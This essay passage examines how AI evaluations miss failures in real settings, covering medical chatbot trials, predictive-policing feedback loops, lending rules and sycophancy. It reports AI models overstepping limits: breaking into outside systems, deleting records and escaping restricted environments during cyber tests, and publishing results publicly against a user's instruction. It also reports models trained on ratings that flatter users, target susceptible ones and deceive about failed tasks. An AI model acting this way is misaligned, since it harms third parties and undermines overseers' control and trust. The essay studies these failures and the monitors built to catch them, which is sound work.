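The control group did better at naming a relevant condition, with odds of success 1.76 times those of the people with a model. If a third of the people with a model succeeded, for example, about 47% of the control group would have. The models alone chose the right action 56.3% of the time on average. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group.

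The scoring may exaggerate the gap between a model alone and a model with a user. An answer counted as correct if it included one matching condition, so a model that listed several conditions had more chances to be right than a person who listed one or two. But this can't explain why people with a model did worse than people without one. The participants were also imagining their symptoms, and someone with actual symptoms might describe them better or worse.

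Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted the problem. On medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions, the models sometimes scored above 80% where their users scored below 20%. When an AI model played the patient instead, the simulated patients did much better than people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. They were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, their choices of action were either all right or all wrong.

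The simulations also did not show which scenarios would cause trouble. For GPT-4o, when simulated patients chose the right action 10 points more often in one scenario than in another, real people did so only about 3 points more often. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the simulated and real results. Simulated users can still show how a model responds to a given message, as in the tests on users in crisis, but this result is a good reason not to assume that real users would write those messages or follow the replies.

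### Newer models and other users

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models they tested are now about two years old. Newer models give better medical advice on their own. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended exactly the right level of care in 77.3% of 150 responses about breathing problems, and too low a level in 4.7%. But that test had no human users, and the older models had already done well without them.

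Several newer studies cover parts of the problem, but none repeats the trial with the general public. Two suggest that conversation itself still causes errors. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) compared models with resident physicians on 60 difficult cases, with up to 20 turns per case to question a simulated patient. The physicians diagnosed 48% of the cases correctly and the models 27%, and the models tended to stop asking questions too soon. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found that models accepted a user's incorrect medical claim 2.8 times as often over several turns as in a single exchange.

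Other studies show that the result depends heavily on the user. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, those with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. Medical students know which symptoms matter and can recognize a plausible diagnosis, both of which Bean's participants had trouble doing. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based biology tasks. Novices who could consult several frontier models beat the control group on seven of eight benchmarks, but the models alone often did better than these novices. So newer models can clearly help beginners, though beginners may still not make full use of them.

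Even for physicians, a feature that improves one kind of decision can worsen another. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) examined cases in which a physician and a model disagreed. When the advice came with a source that seemed to support it, physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% without one. Physicians who had been right resisted incorrect advice 35% of the time with such a source, compared with 92% without one.

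Whether sources help overall therefore depends on how often the model is right. Let q be the share of disagreements in which the model is right and the physician wrong, and assume that in the rest it is the other way round. The physician ends up with the right answer more often with a supporting source if

0.77q + 0.35(1 − q) > 0.34q + 0.92(1 − q)

which requires q > 0.57. The same feature would make a good model more useful and a mediocre one more dangerous. (The physicians judged for themselves whether a source supported the advice, so the cases with and without support may differ in other ways.)

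The answer format a test requires is also part of the setting. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues) reported that OpenAI's consumer health product recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that this rate comes from variations on only four cases, and that the prompts required the model to choose a lettered answer and forbade it to ask questions. They ran the four original cases on six other models. The failure rate was 17% with the original prompt, 50% when the models answered a patient-style message in their own words, and 21% when they answered the same message by choosing a letter.

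All the free-text "failures" advised the patient to see someone the same day, which the graders counted as less urgent than "emergency department now", so they are weak evidence that natural conversation is more dangerous. In 60% of the free-text answers, the model also told patients to check or report something that might make the case more urgent. Whether such an answer is safe depends on what the patient does next, which a test with one message and no patient can't measure. In an earlier experiment with different scenarios, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found instead that models scored 6.4 points higher with natural messages. They didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, so their result mostly casts doubt on the 52% figure without providing a replacement.

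### The same model through two interfaces

Evaluators usually reach a model through its programming interface (API), which lets software send prompts directly. Most people use a chat product, where the developer adds instructions, moderation and tools. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) compared API and chat access to GPT-5.3 Instant, then the default model for logged-out ChatGPT users.

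They took 401 multiple-choice questions from BBQ (a test of social bias) and SafetyBench (a test of safety knowledge). They asked each question three times through each interface, with and without web search, and collected 4,812 responses.

| Benchmark | Web search | Correct through the API | Correct in the chat product |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | off | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ | on | 77.8% | 75.9% |
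| SafetyBench | off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench | on | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Without search, the chat product was slightly less accurate than the API on both benchmarks, but the difference was statistically significant only on SafetyBench, where the chat product's odds of answering the same question correctly were about half as high. Encarnación and colleagues describe it as roughly half as likely to be correct, which confuses odds with probability; the gap in accuracy was 2.6 percentage points. With search on, the chat product was significantly more accurate than the API on SafetyBench. An evaluator who tested only the API would therefore have overestimated the chat product's accuracy with search off and underestimated it with search on.

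Search made a bigger difference than the interface, lowering the API's accuracy on SafetyBench by almost 8 points. Some of the difference between the interfaces is random, since answers often changed when the researchers repeated a question through the same interface. Answers differed between the two interfaces 1.14 to 1.30 times as often as they differed between repeats on the less consistent interface.

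The model declined to answer only six times, all on BBQ with search off, and it never declined the same question in all three runs. Encarnación and colleagues argue that a refusal is useless as a safeguard if the user can ask again and get an answer. They are right, but six refusals to multiple-choice questions about bias are very weak evidence of how often repeating a dangerous request would get past a refusal. For this model, the API results predicted the chat product's accuracy fairly well but were a poor guide to the sources a user would see, since only 4% of the cited web pages appeared in both.

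### Four tests that reached the real internet

An AI agent can cause harm without a person first deciding whether to accept its advice. In that case, the setting consists mostly of what the agent can access, what its instructions permit, and whether it can finish its task.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models got into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional organization's computers. The instructions told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. None of the instructions said which systems were off limits, and the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

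Claude Mythos 5 caused the most serious incident. It published harmful software in a public repository, where 15 outside systems installed it, and then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into an outside system after its assigned target had shut down, and stopped when it recognized a real company. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 did something similar after repeatedly trying and failing to abandon its task.

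When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents in July, it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly called the internet a simulation. It has since withdrawn much of that defense. Its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled only about 1% as real in its written reasoning. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuing a task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

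The researchers also replayed parts of the incidents with small changes, and the changes that mattered differed between models. Opus 4.7 usually recognized that its target was a real company, so further evidence of this had almost no effect. The model continued to interact with the company's system in 67% of replays, down from 69%. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. Mythos 5 continued even when hints made it say that the target might be real, but an unambiguous statement that it was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by its original route.

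The timing of the reminder also mattered. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the permitted targets was the last item in its context, but 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. An evaluator who tested the instruction only in short exchanges would have overestimated how well it worked.

### The untested combination

Anthropic states that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehavior this severe. It had never tested behavior in a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within the exercise's limits.

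Evaluators can easily miss a combination like this even after testing each of its parts. The features of a setting, such as whether the task is possible and whether the network is real, combine in as many ways as people's attributes do. An auditor can often find the members of a subgroup in existing data, but a safety evaluator has to build each setting and run the model in it.

The overall rate of harm is a weighted average over settings:

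rate of harm = sum over settings of (share of runs in that setting) × (failure rate in that setting)

Suppose a dangerous combination occurs in one run in 100,000, and a model does serious harm in 82% of those runs and never otherwise. The overall rate of serious harm is 8.2 per million runs. An evaluator who tests 1,000 ordinary runs would almost certainly miss the failure, but one who builds the combination will probably see it on the first attempt.

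After the incidents, Anthropic built such settings. An AI auditor simulated hacking exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets, and graders looked for severely harmful actions, such as breaking into an outside party's system or deceiving a person. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took such an action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The researchers also simulated coding tasks that a model could complete only by leaving its restricted environment, and a simplified version of the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

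| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the restricted environment | Attack on the simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 did worse than its other released models across all the replications. The results don't quite support this, because Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the restricted environment more often than Mythos 5 did. The ranking of the models therefore depends on the setting, and so does whether a given model passes. For example, Mythos 5 would pass a test consisting only of the Hugging Face scenario.

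These percentages don't predict how often the models would do harm in real use, because the auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior and Anthropic doesn't know how often the necessary conditions occur, which is the other half of the formula. The newer models also did serious harm only when their reasoning described the environment as a simulation, which it was, so the results may not carry over to real systems. The fall from 82% to around 30% is more convincing than either number alone, since every model faced the same kind of scenario.

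### Choosing between two versions of Mythos 5

Anthropic had trained another version of Mythos 5 but decided against it. That version's training included some early exercises designed to teach a model appropriate limits, for example by giving it an impossible task and rewarding it for accepting that the task couldn't be done. Anthropic had doubts about the quality of these exercises and weak evidence that they made the model lazy, so it left them out of the version it chose. It also trained the chosen version to ask fewer needless questions.

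The version without the exercises did slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests. But its results were comparable to those of the earlier Mythos Preview, and the decline was within the variation Anthropic had previously seen between runs. Employees found this version much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

Anthropic now considers removing the exercises a mistake, made with imperfect information. In a later experiment, it continued training a partly trained Mythos 5 with a broader set of these exercises. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. This is evidence that such exercises help, but it doesn't show that the rejected version would have avoided the incident, because that version's exercises were fewer and less developed. Anthropic says only that removing the exercises likely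 contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

Two versions may not be equally safe even if the decline from one to the other is small and within the usual variation. If one version misbehaves in 2% of 500 test runs and the other in 3%, the difference could easily be due to chance, but if it is real, the second version misbehaves 50% more often. The tester would need about 3,800 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference.

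"Run to run" can also refer to variation between training runs. Two models trained in the same way will differ somewhat by chance, and testing each one more won't change that. This variation matters to a researcher who wants to know whether the exercises work, but much less to a developer choosing which of two finished models to release. If one model really behaves worse, its users will get the worse behavior whether the cause was the missing exercises or chance in training.

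The alternative also had a drawback, because a model that gives up too easily or keeps asking questions is less useful. Still, Anthropic treated uncertainty in almost the opposite way from Amsterdam. The city gave up its welfare model because it could not be certain that the model was fair, while Anthropic released the more usable version because it was not certain that this version was worse. Neither rule is right in general, but for a model that can attack computer systems, an inconclusive decline is a good reason to run more tests before deciding, especially in unusual settings, where the difference could be large even if it is small on average.

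### Failures that take hours to appear

A model can also create a new setting by working for longer than its predecessors. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model the company designed to work on its own for very long periods. In limited internal use, staff saw failures that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured.

In one case, a user told the model to post its results only to an internal channel, but the model published them on a public site, following the instructions of the benchmark it was working on. Earlier models had run into the same restriction and given up. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. OpenAI paused access to the model.

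A longer run gives a model more chances to fail, even if its behavior at each step stays the same. If each action had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing a boundary, the chance of at least one crossing would rise from about 0.2% over 20 actions to 18% over 2,000. The incident with Mythos 5 lasted nearly 1,900 actions. Real actions are not independent, and the risk per action can rise as a run goes on. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, which fits Anthropic's experiment with the reminder. If the risk does rise, an evaluator who measures the failure rate per action on short tasks and assumes it stays constant would underestimate the risk of long runs.

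A grader who looks at one action at a time may also miss the problem, because a series of individually acceptable steps can lead to something the user would never have approved. This is the framing trap again, except that the evaluation is limited to a single action instead of a single model.

OpenAI turned the failures into new evaluations, trained the model to retain instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. When it replayed a small set of the problematic cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. Because OpenAI built the safeguards in response to these same failures, the weeks of later use are better evidence than the replay, though OpenAI doesn't report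 how many runs they included.

### The developers' reply

Anthropic responded to the alarm over its incidents by saying they were severe cases of biased reasoning and recklessness, failings its earlier system cards had already described. The models kept to their assigned exercises, never coordinated with other agents and never tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic considers similar incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

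It also notes that the tests lacked safeguards. The classifiers that screen its released products for cyberattacks would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and a separate check on its coding agent's actions would have blocked two of them. A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which was the worst.

Much of this is persuasive. Millions of people use these models without giving them offensive hacking tasks, and a failure rate from a cybersecurity exercise tells them little about their own risk. But the classifiers react to the exercise's instructions almost immediately, which makes them better evidence about users who ask for an attack than about harm that grows out of an innocent request. (They did also flag more than 40% of the models' turns when they saw only the actions.)

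The claim about unusual conditions is weaker. Mythos 5 tried to leave its restricted environment 59% of the time on a set of ordinary software and data engineering tasks, and Anthropic concludes that the behavior isn't unique to cybersecurity. OpenAI's model misbehaved while doing research for the company's own staff. In each case, an obstacle stood between the model and its goal, and people who give agents real work will often create one by accident, through a missing permission or a broken tool.

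Several layers of protection help most when they fail independently. If two independent layers each fail in one run in 100, both fail in one run in 10,000. If testers deliberately switch one off, the failure rate rises to one in 100. In Anthropic's incidents, the testers had removed the classifiers on purpose and lost the isolation from the internet by mistake. The models involved did not behave well, although Anthropic accepts that its models should do so even when the other layers fail.

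### Testing the model together with its setting

The lesson from the courts applies most directly to chatbots that give advice. Developers already know how to test a model with real users, and such tests need not be expensive. Bean and colleagues paid their 1,298 participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, and collected the data in under eight weeks. Staff and doctors would have cost much more, but a company that releases a health product to millions of people can afford a trial like that. The trial would also need a control group, since without one Bean and colleagues would not have discovered that people did better with their usual sources than with a chatbot.

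User trials are less suitable for testing severe harms, because it is unethical to let volunteers in crisis talk to an untested model. Developers still have to rely on simulated users to test for these harms, despite the limits of simulation.

Agents are easier to test realistically in one respect, because an evaluator can copy a company's files, permissions and software much more faithfully than a language model can imitate a frightened patient. The evaluator can also withdraw a permission halfway through, make the task impossible, or let the agent run for as long as customers will. Anthropic has added impossible tasks to its tests and is adapting them to include runs of thousands of turns, but this will catch problems only in the combinations of conditions that someone thinks to build.

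The comparison with courts fails here because a general-purpose model is used in many more settings. A court system can study its own judges, as Albright did for Kentucky, but the model's developer never sees its customers' rules and staff. Raman and colleagues therefore ask companies that build a model into their products to evaluate it there, and ask the model's provider to disclose whom it supplies. A hospital that offers patients a chatbot can find out whether they understand its advice, which the developer can't learn from a benchmark. A small clinic probably can't run such a trial and would have to rely on results from hospitals with similar patients.

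## Feedback between a system and the people it affects

Once a system is in use, its outputs can change the cases it receives next. The gap H − C in the opening formula is the harm that this influence adds or removes. In policing, a program's forecasts determine where officers look for crime, and therefore which crimes enter the data used for its next forecasts.

### Patrols follow records and records follow patrols

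Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will occur, and police send extra patrols to those places. Officers record more crime where they patrol, so the new records raise the forecast for the same places, which brings more patrols and more records.

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) studied this problem with drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without relying on police data, they combined a national survey with an artificial population that matched the city's residents. By this estimate, drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but some largely non-white, low-income neighborhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

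Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, one of the largest vendors, on the city's records for each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about equal. This run assumed that extra patrols find no extra crime, so the disparity came from bias in the old records rather than from a feedback loop. In another run, they added 20% to the recorded crime wherever the algorithm sent patrols, and fed the additional crimes back in. The gap between the forecasts for targeted areas and those for other areas then kept growing. They describe such software as "predicting future policing, not future crime".

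The Markup (2021), a news outlet, points out that the study used no actual PredPol predictions. The 20% was also an assumption, and national survey data may not describe Oakland well. The study shows how a feedback loop would work in Oakland, but it can't show that any city had one.

### Two districts with almost equal crime

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, use a simple model to work out where such a loop ends. In the model, an urn contains balls of two colors, one for each of two districts. Every day the police draw a ball and patrol the district of that color. If they find a crime, they put the ball back with another of the same color. The mix of balls therefore represents the crime records so far.

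Suppose a patrol finds a crime 11% of the time in the first district and 10% of the time in the second. Patrols in proportion to crime would be split 11/21 to 10/21, or about 52 to 48. If the first district now gets a share x of the patrols, its expected share of new records is

0.11x / (0.11x + 0.10(1 − x))

| First district's share of patrols | Its share of new records |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% |
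| 60% | 62.3% |
| 75% | 76.7% |
| 90% | 90.8% |
| 100% | 100% |

Whenever the first district has less than 100% of patrols, its share of new records is higher than its share of patrols, so its share of patrols keeps drifting upward. Ensign and colleagues prove that the process ends with every patrol in the first district.

With rates this close, though, the drift is very slow. If each district starts with 100 records, the average path takes about 14,000 more records to reach 60% and over 23 million to reach 75%. A real city would notice the effect of the starting records much sooner. Suppose crime is equal in both districts, but the first starts with 60 records and the second with 40. The split will usually settle within about 5 percentage points of 60 to 40, and further patrolling will not correct it.

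The drift is faster when crime rates differ more or when old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland districts with the most records, removing 1% of the balls from the urn each day. Based on estimated drug use, the first district should have received 56.7% of patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share moved toward 100%.

Their correction is to discard each recorded crime with a probability equal to the district's current share of patrols. If the first district gets 90% of patrols, the program ignores 90% of the crimes that officers find there and 10% of those they find in the second. The chance of adding a record on a given day is then

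first district: 0.9 × 0.11 × 0.1 = 0.0099

second district: 0.1 × 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.0090

The ratio is 11 to 10, as it should be, and it stays the same at any other split. However, at 90% the program discards about five-sixths of its data. Survey statisticians get a similar result by giving less weight to people they were more likely to sample. The correction doesn't require access to the program's internals. When Ensign and colleagues applied it to PredPol's inputs, the forecasts remained noisy but fluctuated around the right split.

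All of this assumes that patrols find crime at its true rate. If officers are quicker to make arrests in one district, the corrected program will learn their habits.

### What happened in Los Angeles

Residents also report crimes, and their reports don't depend on where the patrols are. In the urn model, these reports reduce the error without removing it. In the 11% and 10% example, if they make up half the weight of the data, the first district ends up with 53.6% of patrols instead of 100%. The correct share is 52.4%.

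This may help to explain a reassuring field result. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analyzed an experiment in three Los Angeles police divisions. Each day, officers received a map of target areas drawn up either by an algorithm or by a human analyst, with the choice made at random. The ethnic mix of the people they arrested didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of day. (The Markup describes this as research by PredPol's founders.)

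The algorithm used reports of burglary and car theft, which mostly come from victims, so police discoveries could contribute little to a feedback loop. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answers a related objection by noting that the Oakland data were also police crime reports. But few people report their own drug purchases to the police, so police discoveries probably matter much more for drug crime.

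The experiment was also unlikely to detect a slow feedback loop. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random, and crimes from both presumably went into the same records. Any bias that built up over months could therefore have affected both maps. Brantingham and colleagues add that they can't tell whether arrests were biased under both methods. Their result is good evidence that the algorithm was no worse than an analyst for those crimes over those months.

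### A fair lending rule that lowers credit scores

Feedback can also make a rule harmful when the rule passes a disparity audit. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, consider a bank that lends on the basis of credit scores. In their simulations, a borrower gains 75 points by repaying and loses 150 by defaulting. For someone who repays with probability p, the expected change is

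75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

which is positive if p is above two-thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what it earns on a repaid loan, the bank makes a profit only when p is above 80%. A bank that cares only about profit therefore lends to people who, on average, will gain from the loan.

Now require equal lending rates for two groups. In an invented example, group A makes up 18% of the population. Thirty in every hundred of its members would repay with probability 90%, and the other seventy with probability 50%. In group B the numbers are eighty and twenty. Without the rule, the bank lends to 30% of group A and 80% of group B. With it, the bank earns most by lending to 80% of both. The average change in group A's scores is

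without the rule: (30 × 52.5) / 100 = +15.75

with the rule: (30 × 52.5 − 50 × 37.5) / 100 = −3

An auditor who compares lending rates would pass the bank that lowers group A's scores and fail the one that raises them.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied their model to 301,536 real credit scores from 2003. Equal lending rates lowered the average score of Black people when a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, but not when it cost ten times the profit, because the bank then lent much less. Equal opportunity, which requires equal lending rates among the people who would repay, caused no decline in either case. But in the invented example it would lower group A's average by nearly 5 points, and Liu and colleagues prove that either rule can raise scores, lower them or leave them unchanged.

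The model leaves out some harms of refusing a loan. It assumes that a rejected applicant's score stays the same, but someone who can't borrow to buy a car may lose a job. A fairness rule is also less likely to do harm if the bank underestimates how many people in group A would repay. For these reasons, the study is only weak evidence against equal lending rates in practice. It still strongly supports the conclusion that an auditor can't judge the effect of those rates on the day of the loan.

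One response is to include the later effect in the fairness criterion. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a training method that keeps the chance of an unfair long-term result below a limit set by the user. The method needs enough data, and a lender has to wait for loans to come due before it knows how they affected people.

### The general form

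Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of such cases. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. Write D(M) for the mix of cases that arises when system M is in use. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a system's average loss on the cases it produces itself from its loss on the cases that another system produced. With harm as the loss, M′ as the new system and M₀ as whatever was in place before, the last gap in the opening formula is

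H − C = (harm of M′ over D(M′)) − (harm of M′ over D(M₀))

A developer can estimate the second term before release by running M′ on old conversations, but estimating the first requires releasing M′ or predicting how people will respond to it. The theory assumes that a given system always produces the same mix of cases, so it doesn't describe a user whom the same chatbot changes a little more every month.

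When data shift, developers often retrain the model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the loss function is well-behaved and small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data. The resulting model can still be harmful. Suppose 70% of one type of borrower would default if the bank scored everyone at 50%. The bank charges more interest when it predicts more risk, so each percentage point of predicted risk above 50% raises the actual default rate by 0.2 points. A forecast of 70% leads to defaults of 74%. The bank retrains and forecasts 74%, which leads to defaults of 74.8%, and the process converges on 75%.

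The forecast is then perfectly calibrated, and retraining no longer changes it. But 5 of the 75 points exist only because of the forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a later review, describes this as the difference between learning and steering. A model can become accurate by learning what people will do or by changing what they do. A forecast can also make itself less accurate. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a medical forecast that leads to timely treatment, which prevents the illness. An auditor who looked only at outcomes would count that forecast as a mistake.

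### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

Chatbot developers also collect data that their own models have shaped. Users rate a model's replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the developer may use those ratings to train the next version. If users rate flattering replies highly, the next version will flatter them more.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic (too eager to please). The updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added user ratings as a reward signal in training. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because several changes were made at once, it is unclear how much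 of the problem came from the ratings.

Before OpenAI released the model, its behavior tests generally looked good. Its safety evaluations focused on malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. The company also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released it because of the positive signals from users.

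The user trial had nearly the same flaw as the training. OpenAI judged the new version partly by thumbs-up ratings and preferences, so flattery that raised the reward in training would also improve the trial's results. A larger trial would only have measured users' liking for flattery more precisely. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

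Monitoring after release worked much better. By Sunday, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let testers' judgment block a launch even when the metrics look good.

Ratings of a rival's chatbot suggest that the underlying incentive is common. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that, in rated conversations with Claude, those that could weaken a person's own judgment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The ratings covered whole conversations, so users may have been responding to something else in them, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply.

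### Training on simulated users

An earlier experiment suggests that more training on ratings could produce something worse than general flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe it in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained for safety. AI models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model toward replies that got good ratings, collected new conversations, and repeated the process.

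In one setting, the simulated users wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and rated encouragement highly. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage them. When only 2% of users responded this way and the rest preferred sound advice, the model learned to recognize the 2% from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate answers. It also did this when the descriptions didn't say that the user was gullible.

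Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. Even when all the users in training were susceptible, scores on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks often stayed the same. When only 2% were susceptible, the scores were no different from the original model's. The benchmark prompts probably didn't describe such users, so this is another case of the rare-subgroup problem, except that training created the subgroup.

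Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the behavior. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce harmful advice but improved benchmark scores. This is worse than having no effect on either, because it makes the model look safer than it is. They also used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In one setting, the chatbot was supposed to book tickets but the booking tool had failed. The filtering stopped the chatbot from lying that the booking had gone through, but it learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

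These experiments had no real users, and the models are old and small by current standards (the largest had 27 billion parameters). OpenAI describes the GPT-4o problem as a general shift in behavior rather than the targeting of a few people. The experiments are best read as proof that ordinary training on ratings can produce targeting, not as an estimate of how likely it is in a commercial product.

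### Loops within a conversation

A loop can also form without retraining, because each reply affects what the user writes next. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) proposes the name "bidirectional belief amplification" for this and contrasts it with a social media feed, where influence runs mostly from the feed to the reader.

Some of the conditions for this feedback are well documented. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a test of seven model families in which a statement of opinion, such as "I believe the answer is X", led models to agree with a false belief 63.7% of the time on average (range 46.6% to 95.1%). It also describes research in which sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more certain and more extreme, while people rated the sycophantic replies as better.

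Even a careful reasoner could be misled by this loop. Suppose a user is 60% confident in an idea and asks about it in a chat with a bot that always supports whatever the user already leans toward. The user assumes that the chatbot is impartial and that supportive arguments are twice as likely if the idea is true as if it is false. After one reply, the user's odds go from 1.5 to 3, or 75% confidence. After five replies, they are 1.5 × 2^5 = 48, or 98%. A user who started at 40% would get arguments against the idea and fall to 2% after five replies. Both users updated correctly given their assumptions, but their starting points determined their conclusions, as happened with the police records in two equal districts.

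*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) formally models a user talking to a sycophantic chatbot and shows that even an ideally rational user can spiral into delusion. The simulation can't show how many real users behave this way.

*PRISM-X* (2026) has evidence from actual people. It scored each turn of conversations between language models and human users for sycophancy, and did the same with users played by AI. In the human conversations, each side's sycophancy tended to increase the other's. The same was true of attempts to build a personal relationship, for which the effect was 0.074 from model to user and 0.139 from user to model. Both were statistically significant, but they are small. If the model's score rises by 1, the amount that returns through the user is only

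0.074 × 0.139 ≈ 0.01

This ignores any tendency of each side to continue as it began, which would strengthen the loop. Still, it describes a mild mutual influence in typical conversations, not a runaway process. If severe spirals are common enough to matter, they probably involve unusual users or much longer conversations.

An agent that remembers earlier sessions can extend the feedback loop beyond one conversation. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that every component that lets an agent adapt to its user, such as memory, also lets sycophancy accumulate. OpenAI reported that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

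### Loops among agents

AI agents that read one another's work could form a feedback loop with no person in it. Suppose one agent writes a guess in a shared file, a second repeats it in a report, and the first later reads the report as confirmation. The agents have then counted one guess as two pieces of evidence, much as police who rely on their own records count a patrol decision as evidence of crime. Agents might avoid this by adapting Ensign's correction and giving a claim less weight the more their own output contributed to it, but they would have to record where each claim came from.

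Two models in conversation don't necessarily reinforce each other, however. In the simulated conversations in *PRISM-X*, a language model played the user. The simulated users became highly sycophantic as soon as they had something to respond to, and grew more so afterward. But when a simulated user's sycophancy rose, the other model became less sycophantic at the next turn. This is weak evidence about teams of agents working on a shared task, because it comes from a single arrangement in which one model was instructed to act as a person. An evaluator would have to run the actual team, because tests of each agent alone contain no messages from the others.

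### Why a test of single replies can't detect a loop

A test of single replies holds the input fixed, and a loop works by changing the input. Imagine an old and a new chatbot that both give harmful replies to 0.1% of ordinary messages and to 5% of messages from users who have become fixated on a false idea. Every week, 10% of fixated users recover. The old chatbot's replies lead 0.1% of ordinary users into fixation each week, and the new one's lead 1%. If all users write equally often, the long-run results are

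| | Fixated users | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Old chatbot | 1.0% | 0.15% |
| New chatbot | 9.1% | 0.55% |

The new chatbot produces almost four times as many harmful replies, but the two would get the same score on any fixed set of saved messages, however large. Deployment simulation has the same limitation when it generates only one new reply per conversation. Grading for sycophancy would help only if the grader could recognize which replies lead to fixation.

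In a multi-turn simulation, the model's replies affect the user's next message. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) describes and adapts Spiral-Bench, in which a simulated user who is open-minded, curious and suggestible talks to a model for 20 turns. The conversations start from subjects such as conspiracies, AI consciousness and mania. A test like this can show that one model encourages a delusion where another questions it.

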